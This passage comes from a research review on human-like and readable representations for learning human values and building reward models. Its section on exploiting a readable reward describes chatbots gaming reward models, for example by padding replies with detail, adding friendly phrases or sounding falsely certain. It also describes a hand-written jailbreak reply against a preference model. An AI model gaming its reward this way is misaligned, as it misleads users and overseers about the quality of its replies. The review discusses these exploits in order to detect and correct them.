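The second claim is that a system learns human values faster if it groups things as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers then obtained similarity scores from sixteen embedding models and four versions of GPT.

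The researchers gave each model's table of similarities to a simple learning agent, which couldn't change the table. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent saw ten actions from a set of 25, picked one and received a reward close to that action's moral rating. Afterwards, it had to choose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

The agent predicts an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. Suppose it has tried stealing sweets and learned that this is 30 points worse than neutral. If its table gives stealing a wallet a similarity of 0.9 to stealing sweets, a simple version of the method predicts that stealing a wallet is 27 points worse than neutral. If the similarity is 0.1, it predicts only 3 points worse, so the agent may well try stealing a wallet.

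Agents chose more moral actions and fewer immoral ones when their similarity tables were closer to people's, both while learning and among actions they had never tried. The pattern also held for most of ten kinds of human rating, including honesty and fairness. One exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. In a control test that rewarded agents for the number of characters in a description, human similarities were not the best guide.

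These comparisons can't show that human-like similarities caused the improvement, because a better language model may be both more human-like and more useful in other ways. In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gradually blended each model's table with the human one, and every model improved. This is stronger evidence that human-like similarities caused the improvement, though blending in the table of a much better embedding model might also have helped.

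The researchers also ran more than 2,300 simulations, in which the rank correlation between a table's accuracy and the average reward was between 0.65 and 0.75. However, they calculated the accurate similarities from the moral scores themselves, so an accurate table already contained the answer. A more informative result is that agents with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a standard method that used no similarities.

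Similarity can mislead an agent when two similar actions deserve different ratings. For example, someone who groups actions by topic would put returning a lost wallet together with keeping it. The text embeddings that Blair and colleagues tested had a similar problem.

Chatbots may gain less from human-like representations than simple agents do. When nine chat models chose actions directly from the text, most took fewer than one immoral action on average, and the correlation between how human-like their similarities were and their reward was only 0.1. Wynn and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned most of what this task requires from training on human preferences. The moral ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all 50 actions came from one category of an ethics dataset, so a harder and broader test could produce different results.

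This study concerns values, but people rated the similarity of two actions at a time, and the tables had no named dimensions. In *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026), 115 people judged which of two pairs of words or images was more alike. Twelve current embedding models only partly matched their judgments, which leaves some room for improvement.

### Human-like models of objects

Most other work on human-like representations concerns objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared more than 75 vision models and found that training data and training objectives strongly predicted how human-like a model's similarities were, while size and architecture hardly mattered. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) put 35,000 anchor questions about 128 objects to each of 77 language models. Models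 trained to follow instructions had more human-like representations, and the number of parameters again mattered little. Ordinary instruction training may therefore already provide some of what special training on similarity judgements would add.

Muttenthaler and colleagues have also used human similarity judgements to improve vision models. In 2025 they presented AligNet, which trains vision models on judgements about the THINGS objects so that the models organise objects into human-like categories. These results are about recognising and grouping objects, and a model can do both without representing honesty.

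*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses SPoSE's readable dimensions directly. The researchers start with the 66-dimensional embedding from the larger photograph dataset. For each set of three photographs, they find the dimension whose removal most changes the predicted answer. A language model then writes an explanation based on that dimension, for example that two of the objects are metallic. The researchers train models that process both images and text on 80,000 of these explained answers, mixed with about 229,000 general examples.

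The models were tested on 453,642 new sets of three options. The table compares the trained models with the original ones, which either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

| Qwen3-VL model | Original, immediate answer | Original, with reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

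The noise ceiling is about 69%, and the SPoSE embedding reaches about 64%. Training helped, but the largest model gained less than one percentage point over its own reasoning. Scores on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, rose by 3 to 4 points, while scores on MMBench, a general test, fell by up to 3.6 points. The general training examples may account for some of these changes.

It is hard to tell how much the dimensions contributed. E and colleagues compare their models with Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model that other researchers trained on many psychology experiments. Centaur's accuracy was 52%, but it differs from the Qwen models in size and training data. A better baseline would be the same Qwen models trained on the same 80,000 answers without the explanations. Telling the untrained 4-billion-parameter model which dimension to consider lowered its accuracy from 53%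 to 49%.

The explanations were often poor. Another language model judged that 93% relied on the intended dimension, but only 70% supported the answer logically and 73% were factually correct. A model trained on them could learn to name the right dimension but give a bad reason. The researchers argue that the training works despite these flaws because the answer and the dimension come from human judgements. That may be enough for predicting answers, but developers who want to check a reward model's reasons need true explanations.

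### Predicting the side effects of training

Training a chatbot to follow one value can change how it acts on other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite evidence that training chatbots to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They wanted to predict such effects before training, and used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave.

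The researchers trained separate copies of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. One method used direct preference optimization on 4,000 preference pairs per value. The other used written examples of replies that follow the value. Public preference data covered only 49 of the values well enough, so the main comparison is limited to those.

They then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let $a$ be how strongly the original model follows a value in these scenarios, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ how strongly the trained copy does. The effect of the training is

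$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for honesty. If training it on fairness raises the score to 0.8, that closes half of the remaining gap, so $G$ is 0.5. If the score falls to 0.45, $G$ is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of representing a value as a list of numbers. The simplest embeds the value's written description. The others use examples of replies that support or oppose the value. One of these, called a persona vector, is the average difference between a model's internal activations for the two kinds of reply. For each method, the researchers checked whether values with similar representations affected each other more in training.

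Similarity between written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects may not be. For example, training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

Suppose developers use these similarities to guess which of two training effects is larger. If the similarities and effects were normally distributed, the guess would be right about 65% of the time at a correlation of 0.45, compared with 52% at 0.05 and 86% at 0.89. Activations can therefore help developers decide which side effects to test for first, but they can't replace the tests.

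The similarities between persona vectors were much the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, so developers might be able to use a small model to anticipate side effects in a larger one. The similarity of the values in a set also correlated significantly with how well models trained on the whole set withstood adversarial prompts.

None of these representations is sparse or non-negative, and none comes from comparisons of three options. The individual numbers in a persona vector have no names, even though the vector as a whole does. The study therefore supports the claim that representations can predict side effects, but not the claim that readable dimensions can. Liu and colleagues also found that embeddings of two values' descriptions barely predicted how the values interact in training. The names of two dimensions may be no better at predicting how those dimensions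 interact, although a knowledgeable reader might predict more than an embedding does.

Researchers could test readable dimensions on the same task by averaging the loadings of replies that support each value and subtracting the average for replies that oppose it. If two values shared a dimension such as deference to the user, developers would learn that training on one affects the other, and why.

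### Exploiting a readable reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a chatbot trained to maximise its score can find replies that score well without being good. Readable dimensions don't remove this problem. For example, a linear reward head keeps rewarding extra detail long after people stop wanting it. A chatbot could also exploit errors in the function that calculates the loadings, for instance by adding a few friendly phrases to an otherwise cold reply.

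Readable features can help someone write a "jailbreak" reply for a preference model. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers found the features that most affected an open preference model's score, then used them to write one such reply by hand. This single example shows that the approach can work, but not how often.

Developers can also use readable features for defence, by writing replies that exploit them, seeing which replies get undeserved scores, and correcting the reward model before training a chatbot on it. Opaque reward models offer little protection by comparison, because a chatbot finds exploits by trial and error, without needing to understand them.

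Readable features can also show where exploitation is likely. HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject replies that expressed uncertainty, probably because they wanted a helpful answer. A chatbot could satisfy that preference by sounding certain when it has no reason to be. Consistent with this, Movva and colleagues note that earlier researchers found more overconfidence after training on HH-RLHF.

During training, developers could track the chatbot's average loading on each dimension. If the loading for detail doubled while people's ratings stayed flat, developers would know to reduce the weight on detail. This wouldn't work if the chatbot exploited something that no dimension covers. That risk is greatest when the readable features only describe the data and an opaque model supplies the reward. On HH-RLHF, such a model captures far more than the features do.

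### Human bias in human-like dimensions

A representation learned from people's judgements can include their prejudices. E and colleagues acknowledge that stereotyped gender dimensions emerged from judgements about objects. They expect more bias if researchers ask odd-one-out questions about social or moral situations, because those answers depend more on a person's culture. A stereotyped dimension in a reward model would make it easy for the reward head to favour replies that fit the stereotype.

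Developers can see a dimension named "stereotypically feminine" and set its weight to zero, whereas a dense embedding could contain the same stereotype without anyone noticing. But if replies written for women tend to load on both that dimension and "home and family", a positive weight on the second can preserve much of the bias. Developers could check for this by changing only the user's gender in a prompt and comparing the reward model's scores for the same reply.

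A representation can also be biased by what it leaves out, such as a quality that matters to only a few annotators. For the same reason, making a model's similarities more like those of Wynn and colleagues' American participants doesn't necessarily make them more like everyone's.

### Someone has to act

Finding a fault doesn't fix it; in Movva and colleagues' experiment, the improvement came from swapping labels, not from reading the feature's name. They also cite a 2024 study that had already found that training on Chatbot Arena votes made models less safe. Three machine-learning researchers rated 41 of 47 features as helpful for understanding what people prefer, but Movva and colleagues didn't test whether the features helped the researchers make better decisions.

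The right fix depends on the fault. Swapping labels makes sense when people reward dangerous replies. For the sustainability preference, it would be better to collect prompts where the environment is relevant. When people disagree about whether they prefer lists or paragraphs, developers can let each person choose. Developers have to read the examples to tell these cases apart.

Developers also have to decide whose preferences count, because swapping a label overrules the person who voted. Some Chatbot Arena users may have wanted sexual roleplay and voted for it deliberately, so their votes would not be mistakes like those caused by misreading a reply. A readable feature doesn't settle this decision, but it makes the decision visible and lets developers limit it to the relevant pairs.

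### The missing comparison

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that measures how much readability itself improves a trained chatbot. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who report that SARM, the reward model with a sparse autoencoder, did better than standard reward models in alignment tasks. But the autoencoder's pretraining could explain that result even if nobody read the features.

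A controlled comparison would need four reward models, all built from the same base model with the same replies, annotators and annotation budget. Two would have ordinary dense embeddings, and two would have sparse, non-negative dimensions learned from odd-one-out answers. For each type, one team would spend a fixed number of hours inspecting and correcting one model and leave the other unchanged. The researchers would then train the same chatbot with each reward model and ask new people to compare the results.

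This design separates the effect of inspection from the effect of the embedding. Suppose people prefer the chatbot from the inspected model to the one from the untouched model 54% of the time with dense embeddings and 59% of the time with readable ones. The five-point gap would measure how much readability helped the team. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 1,600 human judgements for each of the two comparisons, and a two-point gap would take about 10,000. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because chatbots can differ by chance between runs.

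Researchers could get a clearer answer from less data by planting faults, for example by swapping 1,000 labels so that the labels reward flattery. They would then know exactly what the teams should find, and could record whether each team found it, how long it took, and whether the correction damaged anything else.
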